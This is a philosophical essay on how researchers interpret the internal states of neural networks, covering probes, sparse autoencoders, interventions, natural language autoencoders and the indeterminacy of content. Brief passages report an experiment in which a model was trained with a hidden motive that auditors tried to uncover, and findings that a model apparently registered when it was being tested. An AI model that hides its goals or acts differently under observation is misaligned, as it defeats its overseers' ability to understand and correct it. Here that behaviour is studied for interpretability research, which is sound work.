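An engineer who uses a *probe* chooses the description first. Suppose she suspects that one of SmartCredit's layers represents missed payments. She runs thousands of old files through the network, records the layer's activations for each, and uses the bank's records to label each file "missed a payment" or "never missed one". She then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. If the probe also predicts correctly for applicants it was not trained on, she concludes that the layer represents missed payments. But she took the description "missed payments" from her own labels. If she had labelled the same files by postcode and the probe had succeeded, she would have concluded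 that the layer represents where people live.

With a *sparse autoencoder*, the description comes last. The autoencoder approximates a layer's activations as a sum of components,

$$x\approx\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

where *x* is the list of activations, each $d_j$ is a fixed pattern of activations, and $z_j$ is the strength with which component *j* is present. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many components at once. It doesn't reward components that people can understand. In an example Chalmers discusses, the largest autoencoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million components, of which only about 100 were active at a time.

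Researchers then have to find out what the components stand for, and there are usually too many to inspect by hand. *C²R* (2026), a paper on improving autoencoders, describes an automated procedure. One language model reads 15 samples of text, together with a component's activity on them, and summarizes the text in a short description such as "plural nouns". A second model tests the description by using it to predict whether the component will be active on 15 new samples.

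An *intervention* changes an activation and records what happens to the output. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat one such experiment as the best standard available. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A component with the label "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this component and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". (The components belonged to a second network that imitates Claude, but the answers came from Claude itself.)

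The label "Texas" is a hypothesis here. The researchers worked out what should happen if it was right, and a wrong label could have failed the test. However, the result also fits the component standing for Austin. To rule this out, one could ask the model for the largest city in the state containing Dallas and see whether the same swap changes the answer from "Houston" to "Los Angeles".

Chalmers connects these methods with two principles found in many theories of content. Under an *information* principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. Under a *use* principle, what it represents depends on what it causes. Probes and autoencoder labels rely on information, while interventions rely on use. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract matters such as democracy,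 and use often doesn't determine which of several contents a state has.

### Black and white, or mine and yours?

Early experiments on the board game Othello show how much can depend on the choice of description. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games written as lists of moves such as "E3". The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

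Li and colleagues tested whether the model represented the board by training probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified roughly 20 to 23 per cent of squares, depending on the layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent for an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer, which can compute more complicated functions, misclassified 1.7 per cent at best, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, it was not in a simple linear form.

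Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels. The new labels recorded whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. In the best layer, linear probes for the new labels misclassified only 0.4 per cent of squares. Linear probes for black and white still misclassified 25 per cent in the same tests.

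The labels matter because a linear probe can add activations in any proportions but can't multiply them. Suppose the activations include a number *m*, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number *t*, which is +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is then black whenever *m* × *t* is +1, so a linear probe can read off *m* but not the colour. A probe with an extra layer can compute the product, which would explain why the more complicated probes had succeeded with black and white.

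The new labels also changed the explanation of how the model works. Some parts of the network draw information only from every other move in the list. This makes sense if the model separates one player's moves from the other's, but is puzzling if it tracks colours square by square. The labels also made it simpler to change the model's output. Li and colleagues had adjusted the activations in many small steps until their probe's output changed to a different disc. Nanda and colleagues only had to add the "mine" pattern to the activations to turn an opponent's disc into the current player's. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the model's predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it.

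These successful interventions do not by themselves favour "mine" over "black". On black's turn, changing an opponent's disc into one's own means changing a white disc to black. The older method, based on colours, also did almost as well, with 0.12 errors. The better evidence for "mine" is that one simple pattern works on both players' turns, even though it corresponds to black on some turns and white on others. An engineer can learn this only by looking inside the network, because both descriptions fit the moves equally well.

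But the researchers had to think of "mine" and "yours" themselves, and the poor results for black and white had not told them which labels to try next. They also needed the rules of Othello to work out the correct label for each square. The activations alone wouldn't show that the game is Othello, just as they wouldn't distinguish the bank's network from the racing stable's. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* accordingly tests whether models learn the board's layout "up to isomorphism", that is, up to any relabelling that preserves its structure. (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the experiment with several larger families of language models.)

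Even an accurate probe doesn't establish what produced a particular output. Nanda and colleagues compared how early in the network the probes had the whole board right with how early the model's predicted moves were right. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often towards the end. They suggest that the model may have a shortcut for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of these are legal moves. The board representation still mattered there, since changing it changed the predictions. But a correct representation of the whole board could explain one predicted move and not another, even if the probe works equally well for both.

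### Can the wiring alone identify an output?

In the Othello experiments, people labelled the activations using facts about the game. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tried to identify what a network's outputs stand for without looking at its inputs, its activations or anything it had been used for. Lässig is interested in consciousness. On one view of it, the state of a brain settles what the brain represents, so the same state couldn't equally well represent a red square and a green triangle. Most computer files don't settle what they represent in this way, since one program can read a string of bits as a picture and another can read the same string as music.

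Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten output units, one for each digit, and each unit had 50 weights connecting it to the layer below. Lässig then shuffled the output units so that their order no longer indicated their digits, and tried to work out from the weights which digit each unit stood for.

The method compares the output units with one another. Two units are similar if their lists of weights point in nearly the same direction, as might happen for 4 and 9, which look alike. This gives a 10-by-10 table of similarities for each network. Lässig averaged the tables of five networks whose output order was known, to get a reference table $G_{\text{ref}}$, and then looked for the best match with the table $G_{\text{test}}$ of a shuffled network:

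$$\hat\sigma=\arg\min_{\sigma}\;\bigl\|G_{\text{ref}}-P_\sigma\,G_{\text{test}}\,P_\sigma^{T}\bigr\|$$

Here σ is one way of assigning the ten digits to the ten units, and $P_\sigma$ rearranges the table accordingly. The double bars measure the total difference between the two tables. A computer can try all 3,628,800 assignments and keep the one with the smallest difference.

The result depended on how Lässig had trained the networks. Some were trained with *dropout*, which switches off random units in each round so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one. For ten networks of this kind, the method identified every output unit correctly. For networks trained in the standard way, it identified 38 per cent, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing. The two kinds of network recognised digits about equally well.

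This result poses a problem for Cappelen and Dever's claim that we can't find an AI system's content by looking at its internal structure. Someone who examined only a few hundred weights in one of the dropout networks could say which output means "7". But the method also uses a good deal of information from outside the network. The reference table comes from networks whose outputs Lässig could already label, and the search assumes that the new network is also a digit classifier. In Lässig's terms, the experiment measures how ambiguous the weights are *given a context*, not on their own.

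Lässig thinks this limitation is practical, not fundamental. Another classifier could tell from the output weights, with 99.8 per cent accuracy, whether a dropout network had learned digits or items of clothing, so perhaps a better decoder could work out the context as well. To the objection that the method is itself an outside interpreter, like a program that reads a file as music, Lässig replies that the similarities exist in the weights and recur across networks with different numbers of hidden units, whereas a file format is an arbitrary convention. That is a fair reply to the charge that the labels are arbitrary, but the classifier for digits and clothing also learned from networks whose training data Lässig knew, so it still depends on outside information, supplied at an earlier stage.

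Externalists also have two reasons to think that the similarities are evidence of content but don't determine it. First, identical networks can differ in content, as the bank's and the stable's did. If a community wrote the number seven with the shape we use for three, its network could match one of Lässig's exactly, and the method would identify its output for "seven" as "three". Lässig could reply that the output really represents a shape, which the two communities share. The second reason, the low score for standard networks, is harder to answer. Their outputs presumably mean the ten digits just as much as those of the dropout networks do, yet the similarities identify barely more than a third of them. So a distinctive pattern of similarities can't be the only thing that gives these outputs their meaning, although the rest might come from some other part of the network.

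The method also needs enough outputs to compare. When Lässig used only two output units, accuracy was exactly at chance, because the first unit is as similar to the second as the second is to the first. If SmartCredit had two outputs, for high and low risk, Lucie could not use this method to work out which was which.

### From active concepts to what the system represents

Lässig's method assigns a single word to each output, and most labels for components inside language models are also single words or short phrases. As Chalmers's example of killing and humans showed, a reader can't use a list of such labels to tell an order from a prohibition, or a fact from a goal. The same problem would arise if Lucie's bank replaced SmartCredit with a language model that reads letters about applicants. A component labeled "missed payment" might be active for both "she missed a payment in March" and "she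 has never missed a payment". Lucie couldn't learn what the model represented as true of her from a report that the component was active.

Chalmers calls the search for complete contents and the system's attitudes to them *propositional interpretability*. Its long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of what a system represents as true, the probability it assigns to this, and its goals. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move would win. Lucie would need a further kind of log, which links each entry to the earlier ones that were the system's reasons for it.

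Existing methods can find some of a state's meaning inside the network. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a language model's activations and another to find countries. A third probe detects which name goes with which country, and together the three can produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". The result is more than a list of concepts, but the method covers only the kinds of statement that the researchers chose in advance. It also needs examples for which they know the truth, and these are easy to get in an artificial world of names and countries but much harder to get elsewhere. The method seems to apply only to what a system represents as true, because nobody has comparable independent information about a system's goals.

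Interventions have different limitations. Meng and colleagues found activations in a language model that seemed crucial for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". By changing the weights of the layer responsible, they got the model to say "Rome" and even to recommend a flight to Rome to see the tower. The edit may have changed something narrower than a belief, although it looks like a change in belief. When asked which tower Rome has, the altered model did not name the Eiffel Tower, whereas someone who believed the tower was in Rome would be able to.

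None of these experiments shows when a state counts as representing one thing as a fact and another as a goal. Chalmers therefore thinks that researchers have to combine facts about the mechanism with a theory of content. The use principle is a start. Roughly, a system has a goal if it acts in ways that would achieve that goal if what it takes to be true were true. But to work out either a system's goals or what it takes to be true, we must already know the other. A bank's model that refuses Lucie might represent her as a bad risk and aim to avoid losses, or represent her as a good risk and aim to keep out people with new jobs.

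Chalmers doesn't think externalism makes this project hopeless. Researchers who don't know a system's surroundings can describe a content in terms that depend less on those surroundings, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Internal structure is then still one source of evidence about content, along with external facts such as the bank's records.

### How good are the labels?

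The quality of the internal evidence depends on how well researchers' labels fit the components. Researchers usually test a label by using it to predict when a component will be active, but this test detects only some of the ways a label can be wrong.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial data whose features they knew. They created 3,200 features, each with its own direction in a 100-dimensional space, and made each data point by adding about 20 of them together. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder to find the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four autoencoders reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for 71 per cent of its variation. But three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best found 43 per cent. Nearly all the features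 found were among the most common.

For a real language model nobody knows the right answer, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that could learn very little. They fixed some of each autoencoder's parts at random values, or kept the components' patterns within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. If the standard tests detect components that the model really uses, these versions should have done much worse. On the main model, Gemma-2-2B, they did almost as well:

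| Test | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Labels predict when components are active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Single components match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Components allow targeted changes to the output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The labels may still be correct despite these numbers. "Plural nouns" may accurately describe the text that activates a component whose pattern is mostly random, because a language model's activations contain so much information that many patterns will correlate with something. But that correlation would be no reason to think that the model itself uses the pattern to represent plural nouns. (These components are not purely random, because the 37-degree limit lets training adjust their patterns somewhat.) The third row is more surprising because it involves interventions. Apparently, even being able to change an output through a component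 doesn't show that the component is one of the model's own parts.

*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examines labels that experts wrote by hand for 722 components of two small language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the components shared a label with at least one other. They labelled 101 components "plural nouns". Some of their notes mention differences, such as that one component is active in algebra and another in several languages, but the labels leave these out. The usual test measures how well a description predicts a component's activity, so it can't detect this problem: a description that fits a hundred components may predict the activity of each of them well. McCann proposes testing whether a judge can use a label to distinguish the texts that activate its component from those that activate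 the most similar other component.

Components can rightly share a label if they have the same content, and a network may well represent plural nouns in several places. But the notes show that at least some of these components respond to different things. If a bank told Lucie "the payment-history component lowered your score," that label might fit dozens of components, some of which respond to missed payments and others to any mention of a payment.

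A more precise label still wouldn't show that a component affected the output. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, uses sentiment to distinguish three claims about a component: that its activity predicts whether a text is positive, that amplifying it makes the model write more positively, and that the model relies on it to classify texts as positive or not. Evidence for one of these claims is not enough to establish the others. McCann cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues in which labels with high scores did not reliably predict the effects of interventions.

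Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction using a model's refusals of harmful requests. If certain activations usually accompany refusals, researchers can say that the activations predict refusals. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that the activations affect refusals under the conditions they tested. To explain why the model complied with a particular request, they need to know what it would have done with that request if its activations had been different. Joshi and colleagues say the usual test of labels supports only the first kind of claim, though researchers often use its results to say what concept a component stands for.

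Lucie's question is about a single output. Her bank would have to show that an activation tracks missed payments, that it was active when SmartCredit processed her file, and that her score would have been higher without it. The engineer can test the last of these by running Lucie's file again with only that activation changed. But setting the activation to zero might put the network in a state that no real applicant would produce. A safer test would replace it with the value it has for someone very like Lucie who never missed a payment, and the engineer would need the bank's records to find that person.

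### Translating activations into sentences

To address the shortcomings of short labels, researchers can have a language model describe an activation in whole sentences. The best-known tool of this kind is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026). It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the second's reconstruction is close to the original, so a description counts as good if it contains enough information to recover the activation.

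A description can meet that standard without being true or even readable. The two copies could use a code that meant nothing to people, as long as both used it in the same way. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers therefore first train both copies on about 500,000 pieces of text for which Claude has guessed what a model reading them might be thinking. Šekrst and Geld explain that a further penalty then keeps the descriptions close to this initial style. So here too, a second model supplies the descriptions, before the tool has learned anything from the reward for reconstruction.

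The tool does find real information. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated investigators that could use the tool's descriptions identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, without access to the training data that had created it. With other tools, they succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether such descriptions merely paraphrase the model's input. Three models that had learned to hint at different secret words without ever saying them received the same text. The tool gave a different answer for each model, and the differences could only have come from the activations.

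Individual claims in the descriptions are much less reliable. In one of Anthropic's examples, a description mentioned the phrase "wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Anthropic's researchers say they look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that with more training, the descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also include more unsupported details. The paper proposes a different reward that keeps the gain in usefulness while limiting the unsupported details.

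Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between finding the right activation and describing it correctly. The first test compared a description of one activation with descriptions of activations from other conversations. The tool's reconstructing copy selected the right description in all 320 comparisons. The second test compared the description with a fluent version in which one claim had been made false. The copy selected the original only 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, the gap above 50 per cent could easily be due to chance.

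The experiment used one released version of the tool and assumed that the original descriptions were true. Its other conditions were favorable, since the judge could compare each description with the actual activation, which a human reader can't do, and the false claims were about the conversation, which anyone could check. Claims about what the model was planning would be harder to assess. The result fits Šekrst and Geld's main criticism, that a description can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does.

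Denamganaï's second test is the relevant one for a claim about content. "The applicant missed a payment" and "the applicant missed no payment" might lead to almost the same reconstructed activation, since both concern applicants and payments. A tool that can't distinguish the two sentences has identified the state's topic but not its content.

Interventions can test these descriptions as they test labels. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the tool described a plan to end the second line with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the state is related to the coming rhyme. But Šekrst and Geld point out that in such cases the added difference may work like an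 extra instruction in the prompt, which would affect the output whether or not the original description was accurate.

They raise a similar doubt about the tool's best-known use. For 26 per cent of problems on a common programming test, but less than 1 per cent of real conversations, descriptions of Claude's activations indicated that it thought it was being tested. Making the prompts more realistic, or pushing the activations towards or away from the supposed belief, moved the measure in the expected direction. But the same results would be expected if the state represented only that a prompt looked artificial.

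To separate these readings, we could keep the strange request as it is and add convincing evidence that it is genuine. The state should become less active if it represents that the model is being tested, but change little if it represents only that the request looks artificial. Genuine requests that look artificial wouldn't be enough without this evidence. We would expect the model to mistake them for tests, so both readings predict that the state will be active.

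## If several meanings fit, does the explainer discover the meaning or assign it?

Better evidence could separate the two readings of Claude's state, because *I am being tested* and *this prompt looks artificial* predict different results. Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Someone who can't tell them apart is also just short of evidence, since a magnet would settle the matter. But sometimes two readings predict the same result in every experiment. *Indeterminacy* means that all the relevant facts fit several incompatible assignments of content, so no further evidence could decide between them.

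W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that rival translations of a human language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, and that there would then be no further fact about which was right. Suppose a linguist without a dictionary hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean *rabbit*, but it might also mean *undetached part of a rabbit*, since you never see one without the other. To decide between these, she can point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only if she already knows which local word means "same". If she translates that word as "belongs to the same animal as", the answers also fit the rabbit-part reading.

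Donald Davidson accepted much of this but found it less alarming. He compared it to temperature, which one person can record in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit without disagreeing. Some interpretations that seem to conflict may likewise differ only in notation.

If the facts leave more than one reading open, an explainer who picks one seems to do more than discover a meaning. That would support the identity claim (that producing an explanation is itself determining specific contents), because "determine" can mean "settle" as well as "find out".

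### A network that adds

Suppose an engineer studies a small network with two inputs and one output, each of which can be in one of five states, *a* to *e*. She reads these states as the numbers 0 to 4 and finds that the network adds modulo 5, which means it adds the two inputs and keeps the remainder after dividing by 5. For example, inputs *d* and *e* give the output *c*. She reads this as 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2.

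A colleague reads every number as its double, again modulo 5. On his reading *d* is 1, *e* is 3 and *c* is 4, and the network is still adding correctly. Tripling or quadrupling every number works as well:

| | Ordinary | Doubled | Tripled | Quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| *c* | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| *d* | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| *e* | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| *d* and *e* give *c*, as a sum | 3 + 4 = 2, true | 1 + 3 = 4, true | 4 + 2 = 1, true | 2 + 1 = 3, true |
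| *d* and *e* give *c*, as a product | 3 · 4 = 2, true | 1 · 3 = 4, false | 4 · 2 = 1, false | 2 · 1 = 3, false |

The sums stay true because multiplying a total by *k* gives the same result as multiplying each part by *k* and then adding:

$$k(x+y)=kx+ky$$

Interventions don't help the engineer choose among the four readings. If the engineer changes the first input from *d* to *b*, the output changes to *a*, as it should under all four readings (1 + 4 = 0, 2 + 3 = 0, and so on). Symmetry causes the problem, as it did when Lässig's method had only two outputs to compare. Still, of the 120 ways to pair five states with five numbers, 116 make some of the network's sums false.

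Now suppose the network also multiplies when someone flips a switch. Multiplying two inputs by *k* multiplies their product by *k*², so a reading fits only if *k*² equals *k*. Among 1, 2, 3 and 4, only 1 meets this condition, so in this case the network's richer structure leaves only the ordinary reading.

The colleague can defend his assignment only by saying that the switch makes the network multiply its inputs and then triple the result. For *d* and *e* this gives 1 · 3 · 3 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. He assigns 4 to *c*, so the answer is right, and the method works for every other pair too. Quine's linguist did the same thing when she retranslated "same". The engineer can answer that plain multiplication is simpler, but then she is relying on simplicity as well as on the network's behaviour.

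When a network's structure fits several meanings, the way the network is used can settle which one is correct. Suppose a warehouse uses the adding network to turn a carousel of five bins, and an output of *b* makes the motor move the carousel one bin, *c* two bins, and so on. In that warehouse *b* means 1. If another warehouse wired its motor so that *b* moved the carousel two bins, *c* four and *d* one, the doubled reading would be correct in that warehouse, even though the networks were identical. An externalist would expect this, since they say the same about the bank and the racing stable.

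### How many explanations fit a trained network?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every way of removing units and connections, and found 85 subnetworks, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then read the units of each circuit as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit.

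One unit can have several readings because someone has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a unit takes the value 0.1 when both its inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. With a cut-off at 0.3 it is an OR gate, and with a cut-off at 0.7 it is an AND gate. Either reading is possible if the later units can be read in a way that fits it. Méloux and colleagues did not count readings that merely swapped 0 and 1, since these differ only in their labels.

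They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and searching the network for groups of units that behaved like the procedures' intermediate steps when changed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

The search gave similar results on other networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, much as multiplication did in the modulo-5 example. Making a network larger doesn't seem to be enough to remove the ambiguity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

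Many of these results are not cases of indeterminate content. Finding eighty-five circuits that can each compute XOR may show only that the network has redundant ways of computing it. Reading one unit as both AND and OR is closer to Quine's problem, because it gives the same unit incompatible contents. Stricter tests might eliminate some of these readings. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. They found that preferring the simplest circuit would not narrow the candidates to one.

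To show that a network implements a procedure, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the procedure's steps. They usually consider only linear maps, such as the rotation that revealed the same-or-different procedure in Geiger's network. The definition of a match doesn't require this restriction, and researchers seldom discuss it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any map is allowed, every procedure for a task matches every network that performs the task.

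The proof needs some conditions, which they consider realistic. For example, each layer must keep enough information to tell all possible inputs apart, and changing that layer's activations must be able to produce every output. The first condition suggests why the result holds. If the activations still identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can assign each pattern of activations the value that the procedure would have computed at that step. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to find in the network.

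Their experiments went further than the proof by including networks that could not do the task. In one experiment, language models read that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and had to supply "Juana". The proposed procedure checks which of the two people is giving and names the other. A powerful non-linear map matched this procedure to the models in 100 per cent of tests, even when their weights were still random. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

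When Sutter and colleagues fitted the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match failed. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names. Failure on new cases is therefore one sign that a reading comes from the map rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust linear maps because these maps' success followed the model's own performance more closely, but they admit they can't justify the preference formally.

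Tsvetkov argues in the draft *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* that the explainer has more meanings to choose from when interpreting states as whole propositions. The concepts can be ambiguous, and so can the way they combine and the attitude the system takes to the resulting proposition. Because networks represent many features with overlapping patterns, one activation might partly match the pattern for believing that Carol trusts Dan and partly match the pattern for believing that she envies him.

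Tsvetkov also doubts that the probes that output "Greg lives in Italy" had found a proposition. The network may contain separate representations of Greg and Italy that share a tag, which the probe combines into a proposition. This standard may be too strict. If the network uses the tags to answer questions about who lives where, the pairing of Greg with Italy is a fact about the network, even if no single representation carries the whole proposition.

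Another worry in the draft is that a system that believes something may also be disposed to accept endless consequences of it, such as "Greg lives in Italy or the moon is made of cheese". A complete log of its beliefs would then be impossibly long. But those beliefs are compatible, so their number doesn't make any of them indeterminate.

### Discovery, gloss or interpretation

Philosophers disagree about whether an explainer discovers a state's content or assigns it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the view that she discovers it. A network that generalises has picked up structure from its training data, and on their view this structure is an implicit explanation of the network's behaviour, which researchers can extract. When two proposed explanations predict the same outputs, the more faithful one is the one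 whose intermediate steps match the network's activations more closely, layer by layer. Theories that derive content from training history also imply that the explainer discovers it, because the training is over before she starts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder already assumes that features are rarely active and combine linearly. She could still be discovering meanings, just as a geologist and a hiker can use different maps of the same mountain. The XOR results are harder to reconcile with discovery, because the rival readings served the same purpose and met the same standard. A defender of discovery has to find a better standard or accept that there is less to discover.

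Frances Egan takes a different view, which she developed for theories of the brain. A theory of early vision, for example, describes a mechanism that computes a particular mathematical function of the light reaching the eye. In our surroundings, sharp changes in light usually come from the edges of objects, so theorists say the mechanism represents edges. Egan calls this description a *gloss*. It connects the computation to seeing, the ability we wanted to understand, but the mechanism would compute the same function in a world where sharp changes in light had some other source.

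Applied to SmartCredit, Egan's view offers an answer to the puzzle of the two identical networks. "Missed payments" and "missed races" are different glosses on one calculation, so the difference between them doesn't affect the output. The view is harder to apply to the modulo-5 network, where the engineer and her colleague disagree about the mathematics itself. At least until someone connects that network to a carousel, Egan could borrow Davidson's reply that the four readings describe the same structure in different notations.

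Dennett and Davidson hold that a system's states have whatever contents the best interpretation of the system assigns them. If two interpretations tie for best, no further fact decides between them. On this view an engineer can still easily get the contents wrong, because the best interpretation takes account of everything the system does and would do, and she has seen only some of that.

### Is explaining the same as determining content?

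If a model's states already have meanings for the explainer to discover, the identity claim fails, because an engineer who had discovered every meaning would still have to find out which states produced Lucie's score.

Egan's view is closer to the claim, because in her view the explainer assigns the gloss as part of explaining. But the gloss is only one part of the explanation. The calculation is the part that shows how the network got from its inputs to its output, and an engineer can describe it before choosing a gloss.

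The identity claim is most plausible on the view of Dennett and Davidson, that an assignment of contents is correct because it makes the best sense of what a system does. On this view, making sense of the system and working out its contents seem to be the same activity. They differ because, as Davidson himself pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. An interpreter could therefore know everything a loan officer believes about Lucie and still not know which belief explains the refusal.

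The examples in this section show that the account of a mechanism and the assignment of content can each vary while the other stays fixed. In the modulo-5 network, one account of the mechanism is compatible with four assignments of content. In the XOR network, one procedure, with the same contents at each step, matched several groups of units, so the same contents are compatible with several accounts of the mechanism. The identity claim is therefore false on all three views. Followers of Dennett and Davidson can still make a weaker claim, that how well an assignment of contents explains a system's behaviour helps to make it the right one.

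Cappelen and Dever are closer to this weaker claim than their externalism suggests, because they let the meaning of SmartCredit's score depend partly on what the bank can learn from it. Suppose an engineer persuades the bank to read the score as *bitcoin speculator or high risk*, and the bank learns more from its scores as a result. On Cappelen and Dever's theory, her explanation may have helped give the score a new meaning.

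Even so, Cappelen and Dever are not committed to the identity claim. Under their principle, only knowledge counts, so the engineer can't create a meaning by announcing one, and the bank can learn about borrowers without any explanation of the network. They also insist that the facts that fix meaning normally play no part in how people find out what something means. Taken literally, Mścisławski's sentence attributes to them a view that their theory doesn't support.

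### What would make an assigned content wrong?

If the explainer has some freedom in assigning contents, she must still be able to get them wrong. Otherwise, Lucie would learn nothing from them. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man, Alex, who says his pet rock is telling him that it is snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, Alex answers that rocks get their contents differently, from the position of their quartz crystals.

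They reply that a theory of content has to suit the kind of thing content is, and they use recessions as a comparison. Creatures without banks or wages might still have recessions, which could consist in changes to how they barter. But a recession couldn't consist in all of them needing haircuts, which has nothing to do with economic activity. If content is a matter of being true in some situations and false in others, a theory has to explain how a state comes to distinguish those situations, and the position of a crystal doesn't explain that. The unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues tested have a similar fault. They let us find the same procedure in a random network as in a trained one, so we learn almost nothing about either network by finding it.

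In less extreme cases, an assignment can fail because it makes the network's operations come out wrong, as 116 of the 120 readings of the adding network do. It can also fail on new inputs or when someone intervenes on the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require that if an activation represents a property, copying it into the processing of an input that lacks the property should predictably make the network more likely to mistake that input for one that has it. An assignment can also conflict with outside use, as the doubled reading does in the first warehouse.

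Several readings may still fit after all of this. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating what the evidence identifies, which is whatever those readings have in common. In the adding network, "the output is the sum of the inputs" is true on all four readings, but "the first input was 3" is true on only one. The same rule would help Lucie. If an activation could mean either *missed a payment* or *paid late*, the bank can safely tell her that her payment history lowered the score. If it could mean either *missed a payment* or *lives in one of certain streets*, the readings share nothing she could use, and the bank would mislead her by picking one.

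The danger is greatest if content is only a gloss. A gloss is good or bad for some purpose, and the bank's purposes differ from Lucie's. The bank might prefer "payment history" because it sounds respectable, while Lucie wants to know whether her address counted against her. On Egan's view, no one has to accept the bank's choice, since a gloss that misdescribes what the calculation responds to is bad for nearly every purpose. But if two glosses describe it equally well, the explainer can choose between them.

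### When no human concept fits

Instead of having too many readings, a state might have none, because the system sorts things in a way for which people have no concept. Cappelen and Dever call such contents *alien*. In their example, people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. A system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs, and reports that it has found the cause. It lists some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure as instances. The cause may be an undiscovered disease, which would need only a name, or something that cuts across categories such as *disease* and *violence*, so that people wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for.

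Here at least we know that the system is classifying things. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a program that makes maps and keeps improving its methods until its maps mix distance, time and politics in ways no person can follow. Even a language model that writes English sentences might use them to express something other than their usual meaning.

Quine's linguist could try to translate the alien output, but translation requires us to have a concept with the same content, and by assumption we don't. Davidson's method also requires the system to have beliefs and desires, which it may lack. Cappelen and Dever propose two other remedies.

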